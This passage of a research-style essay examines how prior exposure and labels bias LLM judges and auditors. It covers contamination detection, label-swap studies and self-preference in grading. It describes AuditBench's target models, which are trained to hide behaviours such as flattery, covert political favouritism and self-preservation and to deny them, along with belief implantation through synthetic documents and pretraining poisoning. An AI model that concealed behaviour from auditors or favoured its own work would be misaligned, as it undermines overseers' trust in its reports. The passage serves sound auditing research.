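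The research supports the conclusion that pretrial publicity affects jurors even in a fairly realistic trial, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of how many real verdicts publicity changes. About 46% of the federal murder cases that Bruschke and Loges examined had received no publicity, and in many others the trial evidence would have decided the verdict anyway. The experiments are most informative about close cases with heavy coverage.

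The sceptics Bruschke and Loges also argue, in *Free Press Vs. Fair Trials*, that the justice system's remedies are likely to work in most cases. Courts use several at once, and measures that fail separately might work together. Few experiments have tested this, though Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do it in 1986: one group sees no publicity, another sees it, and a third sees it and then goes through a full set of remedies. A fourth group, with the remedies but no publicity, would show whether the remedies reduce bias or just make convictions rarer. Until someone runs that experiment, the remedies have to be judged mostly one at a time.

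| Remedy | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning jurors (voir dire) | Relatively ineffective in two experiments; jurors overrate their own impartiality | Weak when it relies on assurances; questions about knowledge are more informative |
| Plain instruction to disregard | Failed in Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's experiment; lowered verdicts generally in Bornstein and colleagues without a significant reduction in bias | Fails, and can backfire |
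| Instruction with a reason, suspicion and a commitment | Lower conviction rates in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*; mixed results in Locatelli when the reason was vague | Promising, but may cause general leniency |
| Delay (continuance) | Reduced the effect of factual publicity, not emotional publicity | Unreliable |
| Deliberation | Strengthened bias in Kramer, Kerr and Carroll; spread it to unexposed jurors in Ruva and Guenther; removed one slant and amplified the other in Ruva and Coy | Unreliable, and can spread bias |
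| Change of venue or venire | People elsewhere know less and prejudge less; little direct evidence on verdicts | Best in principle, but costly and rare |
| Bias education | No reduction in Jones and colleagues | Failed in the one test described |
| Decision by a professional judge | Wistrich and colleagues found failures with most kinds of information and success with two | Depends on the type of information |

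## Finding out whether a judge has been exposed

A judge model has no record of the documents it trained on, and its developer rarely publishes one. An evaluator therefore has to infer exposure from dates, the training data if it is open, or the model's behaviour. The table lists five checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it needs | What a positive result shows | How it errs |
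|---|---|---|---|
| Compare dates | Publication date of the material; release date of the judge | Exposure was possible | Flags almost everything old; ignores web access |
| Search the training data | An open training corpus | The material was there to learn | Misses rewordings; can't show that the model retained anything |
| Ask for something the judge was not shown | Access to the judge; control items | The judge can recall the item | Counts lucky guesses and good reasoning as recall; misses vague impressions |
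| Change names and citations | Carefully rewritten items | Performance depends on those details | Leaves other recognisable text; rewriting may damage the item |
| Run a membership test | Usually word probabilities; comparable unseen text | The dataset was probably in training | Mistakes other differences between texts for exposure; misses small exposures |

### Dates

Stated knowledge cutoffs are imprecise, so the safe date to compare with is the judge's release date. A sudden drop in the judge's accuracy about past events can help locate the real cutoff. If material was published before the release, the dates show only that exposure was possible. Exposure is likely for a public benchmark, because *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most public test sets with answers will end up in common pretraining collections.

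Even when the material is newer than the judge, the judge may have been trained on older material related to it. A judge released before a system came out may still have been trained on a great deal of text about the previous version. Similarly, an appeal decided last month may follow a trial whose years of news coverage were in the judge's training data.

Web access is another gap, because an auditor model with a search tool can pass a date check and then find the answer online. This is not strictly prior exposure, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which sorts contamination by the safeguard it defeats, includes contamination acquired during the evaluation as one of its five types.

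This kind of exposure at least leaves a record. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks the pages that agents retrieve while answering medical questions for web addresses that suggest a search for the benchmark, text that overlaps with the question, and the answer itself. The answer detector found 83.3% of the leaks that human annotators had identified on one of the benchmarks, with no false alarms.

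### Searching the training data

A few open models, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, have public training data. An evaluator who uses one of them as a judge can search that data for the benchmark item, the case or the system's name. For most commercial judges, only the developer can do this.

An exact search misses reworded material. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool for searching trillion-word collections, also finds near matches. For its tests on seven benchmarks, the paper lists 36 items that only the looser search flagged. A manual check confirmed that, for many of these items, the collection contained the same content in different wording.

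Searching for a benchmark's items will also miss text that discusses the benchmark. Xu and colleagues further pretrained a 500-million-parameter model on research papers about LIAR2, a fake-news detection test. The model's accuracy on LIAR2 rose from 14.6% to 26.1%, although it had not trained on the dataset itself. Training on papers and news articles that never cited LIAR2 raised accuracy to 22.3%, so much of the gain probably came from exposure to the general subject. On GSM8K, an arithmetic test, this kind of training made almost no difference.

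Commentary about a system may be the exposure that matters most for a judge. Searching for the system's name finds this commentary easily, but someone has to read the results to learn whether they praise or criticise the system. Finding an article also doesn't show that the judge learned anything from it.

### Asking for what the judge was not shown

A recognition probe gives the judge part of an item and asks for the rest. Suppose a judge model will assess the arguments in a set of old appeals. The evaluator first gives it only the parties' names and the facts, and asks who won. It is right 80% of the time. On similar appeals decided after its release, which it can only guess from the facts, it is right 55% of the time. If it remembers a share k of the old outcomes and guesses the others equally well, then:

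0.80 = k + (1 − k) × 0.55

This gives k ≈ 0.56, so the judge probably remembers a little over half of the outcomes. Without the newer appeals, the evaluator might have attributed the whole 80% either to memory or to legal skill.

Invented cases are another control. They have no outcome, so a judge that confidently names a winner is making it up. If it is confident as often about invented cases as about real ones, its confidence isn't evidence of knowledge. The same control works for reputations. An evaluator can ask about the honesty records of a real system and several invented ones, then check whether the judge makes specific, accurate claims only about the real one.

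The best test is to ask the judge for something it couldn't produce through intelligence alone. A strong model may work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is unlikely to reproduce the exact wrong answers the question's author wrote. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models could fill in wrong options that the researchers had hidden.

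Evaluators also have to decide how much recall counts as evidence of exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses three thresholds: the model reproduces the whole question, the question with its options or accompanying passage, or all of that and the reference answer. Even a full match does not always show exposure. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model trained on only one sentence of a pair could still produce the other, so the paper does not treat WinoGrande matches as evidence of a leak.

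A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The model may decline to recite something it could reproduce, or a different prompt might have produced it. The model may also have kept an impression without the details, much as jurors seem to forget a news story but still have a feeling about the defendant.

### Asking the judge whether it can be fair

Jurors' assurances of impartiality are poor evidence, and there are reasons to trust a model's even less. Asking the judge whether it has seen the material and can set it aside would be much simpler, but its answer would be weak evidence.

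A judge's promise to be fair is evidence that it is unexposed only if unexposed judges make that promise more often than exposed ones. Developers train assistants to be helpful and even-handed, so both kinds of judge will probably make it. If 95% of each do, the promise doesn't change the odds that a judge has been exposed. Models can also give wrong answers about simpler facts of their own training, such as their knowledge cutoffs. An exposed judge may not be able to tell whether an impression came from articles about the system or from the work it is judging.

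Specific admissions are more useful because the evaluator can check them. If a judge correctly states where a system ranked on a leaderboard, that is evidence that the judge had been exposed.

### Changing names and citations

Another approach is to remove the details that might trigger a memory and see whether performance falls. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tried this on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions drawn from US judicial opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes that case's holding, the legal rule the court established or applied. Models have very likely trained on many of these opinions.

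Arvin had GPT-4o-mini replace the case names, dates, page numbers and jurisdictions with plausible fictional ones, while keeping the legal reasoning. The median passage changed by about 10%. GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.728 on the rewritten questions and 0.744 on the originals. Macro F1 gives equal weight to each of the five answer positions, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both versions of a question 88% of the time.

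This suggests that GPT-4o was not relying mainly on case names, though Arvin says the result is not conclusive. About 90% of each passage stayed the same, so a model could still recognise an opinion by its wording. It is also unclear why 12% of the answers changed. Some may have depended on memory, but any rewording can change a model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini may have introduced errors. Applying the same rewriting to opinions issued after the model's release would show how much change to expect without memory.

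### Statistical membership tests

Membership tests rely on the fact that a model tends to predict text better if it was trained on it. A single passage provides only weak evidence, because plenty of text is easy to predict anyway. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a review of 50 papers, tested three common assumptions behind these methods and found that detectors based on them could do about as badly as random guessing on pretraining data. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) reported a similar result for mathematics problems, and combining several techniques did not help much.

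Other methods pool the evidence from a whole dataset. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models. The methods reached the correct result in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%), and each failed in a different way.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with similar text that the model has certainly not seen. It did well on Pythia, where the two sets were closely matched. But it wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2 tested. The comparison text came from another part of the same benchmark, and the two parts may have differed in difficulty or style.

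Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates imitation text to use in place of real unseen text. A typical benchmark is too small to train a good generator, so the test ended up detecting the difference between real and generated text. With far more data, the test gave 23 correct results out of 32 on Pythia, up from 12.

The third method, CoDeC, gives the model an extra example from the dataset being tested. This usually makes the model more confident about an unfamiliar dataset, but may make it less confident about one it knows. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe it as accurate. Zarzecki and colleagues agree that it can broadly separate training corpora from unrelated benchmarks, but on Pythia it flagged the model's training text and held-out text from the same sources equally.

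A clean result may just mean that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that a test can find 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. With 350 items and a gap of half a standard deviation, the test can detect exposure only if at least about 27% of the items were in training. Detecting a 5% share would require almost 9,900 items. These figures are only a guide, because the formula's recommended sample sizes proved unreliable in all nine settings where the researchers could properly test them. The researchers had to simulate the actual test to get reliable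 sample sizes.

These tests are better at detecting exposure to a benchmark than exposure to a system's reputation. To find out whether a judge has read a set of reviews of the system, an evaluator would need comparable reviews that the judge has not read. Reviews published after the judge's release are the obvious choice, but they discuss newer products and events, and this kind of mismatch produces false alarms.

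Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 55 studies in *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* According to Landgrebe and Smith's summary, the review concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Reasoning models

Detection is even harder for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually learn to do this through further training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Several of the ten detectors they tried could initially detect the contamination. The researchers then trained the models on only clean questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This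 made the detectors less effective, and more reinforcement learning reduced their effectiveness further.

One contaminated model still scored about five percentage points higher on the benchmark than a model trained through the same stages without the benchmark questions, so the contamination was still affecting its score. Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence of contamination to clipping, a common technique that limits how much a single update can change the model. When they removed clipping, a standard detector worked almost as well as before.

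The researchers also contaminated finished reasoning models as a last training step. The models' scores rose, but almost every detector performed near chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't been trained on, so the detectors couldn't tell seen questions from unseen ones. These were fairly small models with heavy, deliberate contamination. A leading judge whose training data happened to include a benchmark would probably show fainter traces, so a membership test that finds nothing is a poor reason to trust it.

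### The tests that certify judges

Evaluators often choose a judge by its score on a public test of judging, but the judge may have seen that test too. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test, has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, all written by GPT-4o. The questions for 154 pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions. Another 154 pairs use questions from LiveBench and 42 use questions from LiveCodeBench, which both add new problems over time so that models are less likely to have trained on them.

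That freshness was useful in 2024, but JudgeBench is a fixed selection, and judges with 2026 cutoffs could have trained on all of it, including the public answer pairs and correct verdicts. Morandi (2026), who uses JudgeBench to test a prompting method in *RTLC*, says that any current judge has almost certainly seen the source collections. Morandi's list of these differs from the JudgeBench paper's, but both include MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. Morandi also reports an argument, credited to Tan and colleagues, that this exposure is unlikely to affect accuracy much, because the judge compares two answers by GPT-4o and doesn't answer the question from memory.

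The argument has some force for code, where many different programs can be correct, but less for exam questions. If the judge remembers that the answer is C, it can choose the response that ends in C without following the reasoning in either response. In one of the standard prompts that Tan and colleagues tested, the judge is told to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, so a remembered answer can directly influence the verdict.

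JudgeBench also shows each pair twice, in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. This catches judges that favour whichever answer comes first, but not memorisation, because a judge that remembers the right answer will pick it in both orders.

Morandi advises repeating the test every few months on new items. JudgeBench's method makes this practical because it can turn any set of questions with checkable answers into pairs. If a judge does clearly worse on new pairs than on the original 350, and the new pairs are no harder, exposure is a likely explanation.

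### Knowing and being swayed

An evaluator can use these checks to learn that a judge has been exposed, but not whether the exposure changes its verdicts. A judge that has read many hostile reviews of a system may still grade that system's work exactly as an unexposed judge would.

An evaluator can't treat a positive test for exposure as proof of a large shift in verdicts, or a negative one as proof of no shift. Mathis found that contamination brought only modest gains in mathematical accuracy, and only at some levels of difficulty, so exposure can have little effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores were still affected after most of the evidence of exposure had disappeared.

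Detection is still useful for deciding where to look for bias. An evaluator can use a recognition probe to separate the cases the judge remembers from those it doesn't, then compare the judge's verdicts on the two groups. But the remembered cases will tend to be the famous ones, which may differ in other ways. Measuring how much exposure shifts the verdicts takes an experiment that varies what the judge knows or believes.

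## How far claims about an AI system move graders and auditors

An evaluator can't make a judge model forget what it has learned about a system and then restore the knowledge. But an opinion of a system can affect a score only if the judge connects the work with that system, and the easiest way to make the connection is to read the system's name. An evaluator can therefore vary the name. A label swap does this as follows:

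1. Choose a set of texts and fix their wording.
2. Make several copies of each text that differ only in the stated author. One copy names no author. The others name different systems, whether or not those systems wrote the text.
3. Have the judge score every copy many times, in random order, with a new conversation each time so that it can't compare the copies.
4. For each text, subtract the average score of the unlabelled copy from the average score under each label.
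5. Average these differences over all the texts, and also check how much they vary from text to text.

Without the unlabelled copy, an evaluator could learn that one name gets higher scores than another, but not whether the first name raises scores or the second lowers them. A label unrelated to quality, such as "version 2", is also useful because a judge may react to the presence of any label.

### The same text under six filenames

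In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) ran a label swap on Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov had written the four texts without AI help and had never put them online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question, and part of a book for general readers. The filename was either a plain "Document" or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Each judge rated the writing from 0 to 10, 152 times for every combination of text and filename, for a total of 10,944 calls.

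| Average difference in score | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Rival AI's name, compared with no name | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Own family's name, compared with a rival's | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| "Chen", compared with "Sergey" | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The largest of these shifts are between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and their direction differs between judges. A rival's name raised the scores Sonnet gave and lowered the scores Argon gave.

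Differences between filenames were much larger within a single document. For the book extract, the gap between the best and worst filenames was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. Sonnet's gap was 44% of the 1.9-point difference between its average scores for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four documents.

Sonnet's average of −0.10 for its own name is small only because opposite shifts cancelled. Compared with a rival's name, the name "Claude" changed Sonnet's score by −0.09 on the assignment, −0.56 on the book, −0.49 on the chess article and +0.75 on the exam answer:

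(−0.09 − 0.56 − 0.49 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ −0.10

The average size of the four shifts, ignoring their direction, is 0.47. Anyone who saw only the −0.10 would think Sonnet barely reacted to its own name. Such gains and losses may largely cancel in a system's total score on a benchmark with hundreds of items, but not for a student graded on one essay or in an audit that depends on a handful of transcripts.

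Repeating each call 152 times gives a precise score for each text, but four texts are too few to generalize from. Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 AI-written texts, eight filenames and 25,920 scores. This time all three judges scored texts lower under an AI's name than under a person's, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Popov estimated that 64% of the variation due to labels was constant across texts for Sol, 63% for Argon and only 18% for Sonnet. Subtracting a fixed correction for each name would therefore leave most of Sonnet's label bias in place.

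The way the label reaches the judge also matters. Popov's main experiments put the filename in the prompt because the service that connected to the models cut off the names of uploaded files. In a small check with Sonnet judging the exam answer, the Claude label raised the score by 0.69 points when the filename was in the prompt and by 0.01 when Claude Opus passed the same text to Sonnet. When Sonnet opened an actual file, the label lowered the score by 0.28. The check covered only one text and one judge, but it suggests that a label swap should present names exactly as the real evaluation does.

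### Reputation or self-preference

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects with older judges. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts, then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, and ratings by up to 12 points out of 100. Gemini voted for its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% of the time with true labels.

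These results look like effects of reputation, but a judge that sees a real model name can also tell whether the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, and they tested the effect of ownership separately by using labels that named no model. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 single-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models wrote nothing, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The same ten models then scored selections from 1 to 7. Each selection was labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

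Across 4,800 scores, work labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than work labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection had no significant effect. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own, but they differed in how the labels changed their scores compared with unlabelled work. Six gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for "other" work more.

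Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was harsh towards its own posts in the blog experiment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores by 0.30 for work labelled as its own in the story experiment. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar tendency to favour its own work, something about the name "Gemini" outweighed it. A poor reputation is a plausible explanation, although the two experiments used different versions of Gemini and different tasks.

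Bad reputations may also matter more than good ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put either "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of otherwise identical answers to 4,500 benchmark questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the GPT-2 label lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points on a 1-to-10 scale, while the GPT-4 label changed them by about 0.01. The penalty ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 across the nine benchmarks. All seven judges in the study showed the same asymmetry when the researchers pooled several kinds of cue, including invented reviewer opinions and the author's social identity.

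Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, removed differences in quality another way. They had one model write two versions of the same summary, then labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of summarising program. Five small open models judged the pairs. With the labels one way round, every net change from the unlabelled verdicts was towards the summary labelled as a language model's, but almost none was when the labels were reversed. This is odd, because judges that simply preferred the language-model label should have shifted towards whichever summary carried it.

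The size of the effect is also unclear, because the main measure is the share of changes that go in the label's direction. That share could be 100% whether labels change one verdict in a hundred or one in two, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. In a different test, the judges reached a verdict under reversed labels, then saw the original ones and changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. This probably overstates the effect of the labels, because a correction may itself prompt a judge to answer differently.

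### Author prestige in peer review

Peer review is a close parallel because a model can learn a university's reputation from the web, just as it can learn an AI developer's. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They credited the papers to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states, and left some copies without an author. They collected 402,500 responses across five types of assessment, with 50 repetitions.

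The model gave papers from the less prestigious universities quality scores that were 1.0% lower when it acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejection 7.2% of the time, up from 6.7%. Naming any author lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with naming none, so here too the presence of a label had its own effect. All ten papers were good enough for *PNAS* to publish, and prestige might matter more for papers closer to the borderline.

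A judge that recognizes a text's real author can spoil any label swap. GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study, even though *PNAS* published them after the model's knowledge cutoff, because preprints and press coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors, so that it would not recognize who wrote the anonymous copies.

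*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports no effect of author prestige. Qwen2.5-VL's scores averaged 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for those with prestigious authors and 7.38 for those with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. But obscure authors still scored about 0.8% lower than prestigious ones with the first model and 0.7% lower with the second. Howell and colleagues found a similar gap with far more responses, so the two studies differ more in statistical significance than in effect size.

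A small effect on scores can also hide a larger one inside the model. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models in which some biases were barely visible in the final ratings but showed up in the probabilities the models had assigned to each possible rating.

### Why the sizes and directions differ

Putting the results on a common scale removes some of the disagreement.

| Study | Label | Shift | Share of the scale |
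|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, four texts | AI or human name | Up to 0.28 on average, 0.85 within one text | 3% and 9% |
| Saraf and colleagues, ratings | One of three AI names | Up to 1.2 points | 12% |
| Chae and colleagues, stories | Own or another model's work | 0.43 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, proposals | Own or another model's work | 0.20 | 2% |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | "GPT-2" | −0.38 | 4% |
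| Howell and colleagues | Less prestigious university | −0.6% to −1.0% of the score | At most 1% |

The 12% from Saraf and colleagues is a maximum, close to Popov's maximum of 9%. The 50-point swing Saraf and colleagues report comes from votes, which exaggerate small differences. If a judge rates two posts 8.0 and 7.9, a label that adds 0.2 points to the second post barely changes its rating but reverses the vote. The judge in their experiment also chose among three posts whose labels all changed together, so a post could lose votes because a competitor had received a better label.

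The size of the effect also depends on what is being judged. Saraf and colleagues found that labels affected ratings of a post's informativeness the most and ratings of its conciseness hardly at all. A judge can see how long a post is, but informativeness is more a matter of opinion. Pretrial publicity likewise has its largest effects when the evidence doesn't settle the case.

Whether a label raises or lowers a score may depend on what the judge infers from it. A judge that sees "Claude" may infer that a machine wrote the text, that a well-regarded machine wrote it, or that the judge itself did. On an essay, the first inference might lower the score and the second might raise it, and the net effect could change with each new text or judge. Reputations also change, and a judge with a 2026 cutoff will have been trained on text about different Gemini models than a judge with a 2024 cutoff.

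### What a label swap cannot show

A label swap shows that a name changed a score, but not that the judge had absorbed claims about the named system. When Llama-3.1-8B marks down an answer from "GPT-2", it may have learned from articles that GPT-2 makes mistakes, or it may infer from the version number that GPT-2 is older and worse than GPT-4, which requires no knowledge of GPT-2 itself. The same problem arises with universities. Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano to write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors, and the model gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and, much more often, tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. Related models have evidently stored beliefs about prestige, but this doesn't prove that such beliefs caused the lower scores.

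The right remedy depends on what causes the effect. Removing articles about a system from the training data would help if the first explanation for GPT-2's penalty is correct, but not if the second is.

Comparisons between judges from different companies also leave the cause of the bias uncertain. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were milder about their own maker's controversies than about other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not. Favourable training text, a deliberate choice by the developer, or a side effect of some other part of training could each produce this pattern, and Finke and Casper do not rule out any of these explanations.

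Three stronger designs can help to isolate what the judge has learned.

### Invented names

One option is to compare a real name with an invented one, which the judge can't have learned anything about. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, did this with consumer brands. Four models without web access ranked five product pages in answer to a shopping question, and the researchers changed only the names on one page. That page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and product names and 3.65 under invented ones, so the real names raised it by 0.44 places. The brand name accounted for 0.30 of those places and the product name for 0.14.

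A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one when both carried the same invented product name. The difference between a famous brand and a little-known one was only 0.05 places and not statistically significant. In this experiment, it mattered whether the model recognized the brand at all, but extra fame added little. If the same is true when models judge AI systems, a new developer could be at a disadvantage even when nobody has written anything bad about it.

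An invented name needs checking because it may belong to a real product. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) chose invented skincare brands by having a model propose 30 names for each type of product, then dropping any name that led one of the tested models to produce specific product knowledge. For AI systems, the invented name should also resemble the real one in form. Comparing "GPT-4" with "Zelora" instead of "Zelora 4" would change the version number as well as the reputation. Even so, an unfamiliar name isn't neutral, since a judge may judge a system more harshly when it doesn't recognize the name.

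### Judges from before and after an event

Another option is to compare two versions of a judge, one with a knowledge cutoff before an event and one with a cutoff after it. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that allows for other differences between the versions, such as ability. Earlier and later versions of Claude and GPT rated 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. If knowledge of how a product fared affects the ratings, the later version should rate successes higher and failures lower. Both versions also rated 65 older products whose outcomes they already knew. Any change in those ratings gives a baseline for differences between versions that are unrelated to new information.

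An evaluator could apply this to judges by combining it with a label swap. Suppose a widely reported incident damages system A's reputation. Both versions of the judge score the same transcripts, once under A's name and once under the name of a system that has not been in the news. If the newer judge is 0.6 points harsher than the older one under A's name, but only 0.2 points harsher under the other name, the estimated effect of the news is −0.4 points. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed how the newer judge treats A, which is doubtful if the judge's developer competes with A's developer.

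### Implanted claims

The most direct method is to train the judge on the claims, much as psychologists give mock jurors news stories to read. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a model write thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, then train another model on them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each false fact, such as an invented account of how Kansas voted on abortion. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

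*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer to a test of reputation. The researchers pretrained models on controlled amounts of text that favoured one of two competing entities, then measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to a favourable sentence when it named the preferred entity than when it named the rival. Varying the amount of text is useful because a real judge may have been trained on a dozen articles about a system, not 40,000. However, a model that assigns praise a higher probability may not give higher marks.

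None of these studies trains a model on claims about an AI system and then has it grade that system's work. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train one copy of a judge on documents that criticise an invented system, A, and another copy on the same number of neutral documents about A. The neutral documents control for familiarity, which may raise scores by itself, as it seems to with brands. Both copies would then grade identical work under A's name and under a second invented name. If the first copy scores the work 0.5 points lower under A's name and the second scores it 0.1 points lower, the criticism accounts for the 0.4-point difference. Because the researchers chose what each copy read, they could attribute that difference to the claims much more confidently than they could with a label swap.

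### What an auditor chooses to test

In all these experiments, the judge receives a fixed piece of work, but an auditor model can also be biased in what it chooses to test. Suppose two systems each fail 5% of tests, and an auditor runs 100 tests on the one with a bad reputation and 20 on the other. It should find about five failures in the first and one in the second. A report that lists failures would make the first system look five times worse, even though every verdict is correct. Reporting the failure rate would fix this if the tests were equally hard, but the auditor may also design harder tests for the system with the bad reputation.

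*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for studying auditors. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and additional training makes it reluctant to admit the behaviour. The auditor is an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 instructed to find out what the target is hiding. It can write system prompts, hold conversations with the target and, in some versions, use one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it must list ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. A separate model counts the investigation as a success if any prediction matches. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

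One of the extra tools gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, the auditing framework, had held with the target. This lowered the success rate to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which other agents almost never considered.

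The summaries helped agents detect some behaviours but made them worse at detecting others. Agents with the summaries detected a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But they detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. So an auditor that reads earlier reports before deciding where to probe may stop looking elsewhere.

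The agents also misread evidence. One target became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy. Perhaps they chose sycophancy because people often discuss it as a fault of AI models, though *AuditBench* did not test that explanation. Because the summaries were in the prompt, these results show how an auditor reacts to what it is told. None of these studies directly tests whether beliefs from training change what an auditor investigates.

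*AuditBench* would be a good starting point for such a test. Its targets play PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, so an auditor should have no preconceptions about PRISM-4 unless its training data included *AuditBench*. Researchers could train one copy of the auditor on documents claiming that PRISM-4 flatters its users, and another on neutral documents about PRISM-4. Both copies would investigate targets that flatter users, targets that hide a different behaviour, and targets with no hidden behaviour. The last group, which *AuditBench* lacks, would show how often the claims about flattery lead to a false accusation.

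The researchers would need to record how many questions each auditor asked about flattery and when it first asked about anything else. They would also need stricter scoring, because an auditor allowed ten predictions could put the rumour first and the truth tenth and still succeed. They should ask for a single answer or a ranking.

Finally, the researchers could separate the choice of tests from the reading of results by giving each auditor's transcripts to two new judges, one exposed to the rumour and one not. With invented scores for how strongly the transcripts suggest flattery, the results might look like this:

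| Who gathered the transcripts | Unexposed judge | Exposed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed auditor | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Exposed auditor | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The verdict shifts by 0.6 across either row and by 1.2 down either column. The larger shift is the effect of the exposed auditor's choice of tests. In this example, swapping labels on finished transcripts could detect only the 0.6 shift.

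## How far knowledge of the benchmark or the case moves the verdict

Hiding the name of the system that wrote an answer does not help when the judge already knows the correct answer to the question. An evaluator can test for that knowledge by changing the answer key. The verdicts should change to match the new key unless the judge is grading from memory.

### The swapped-reference test

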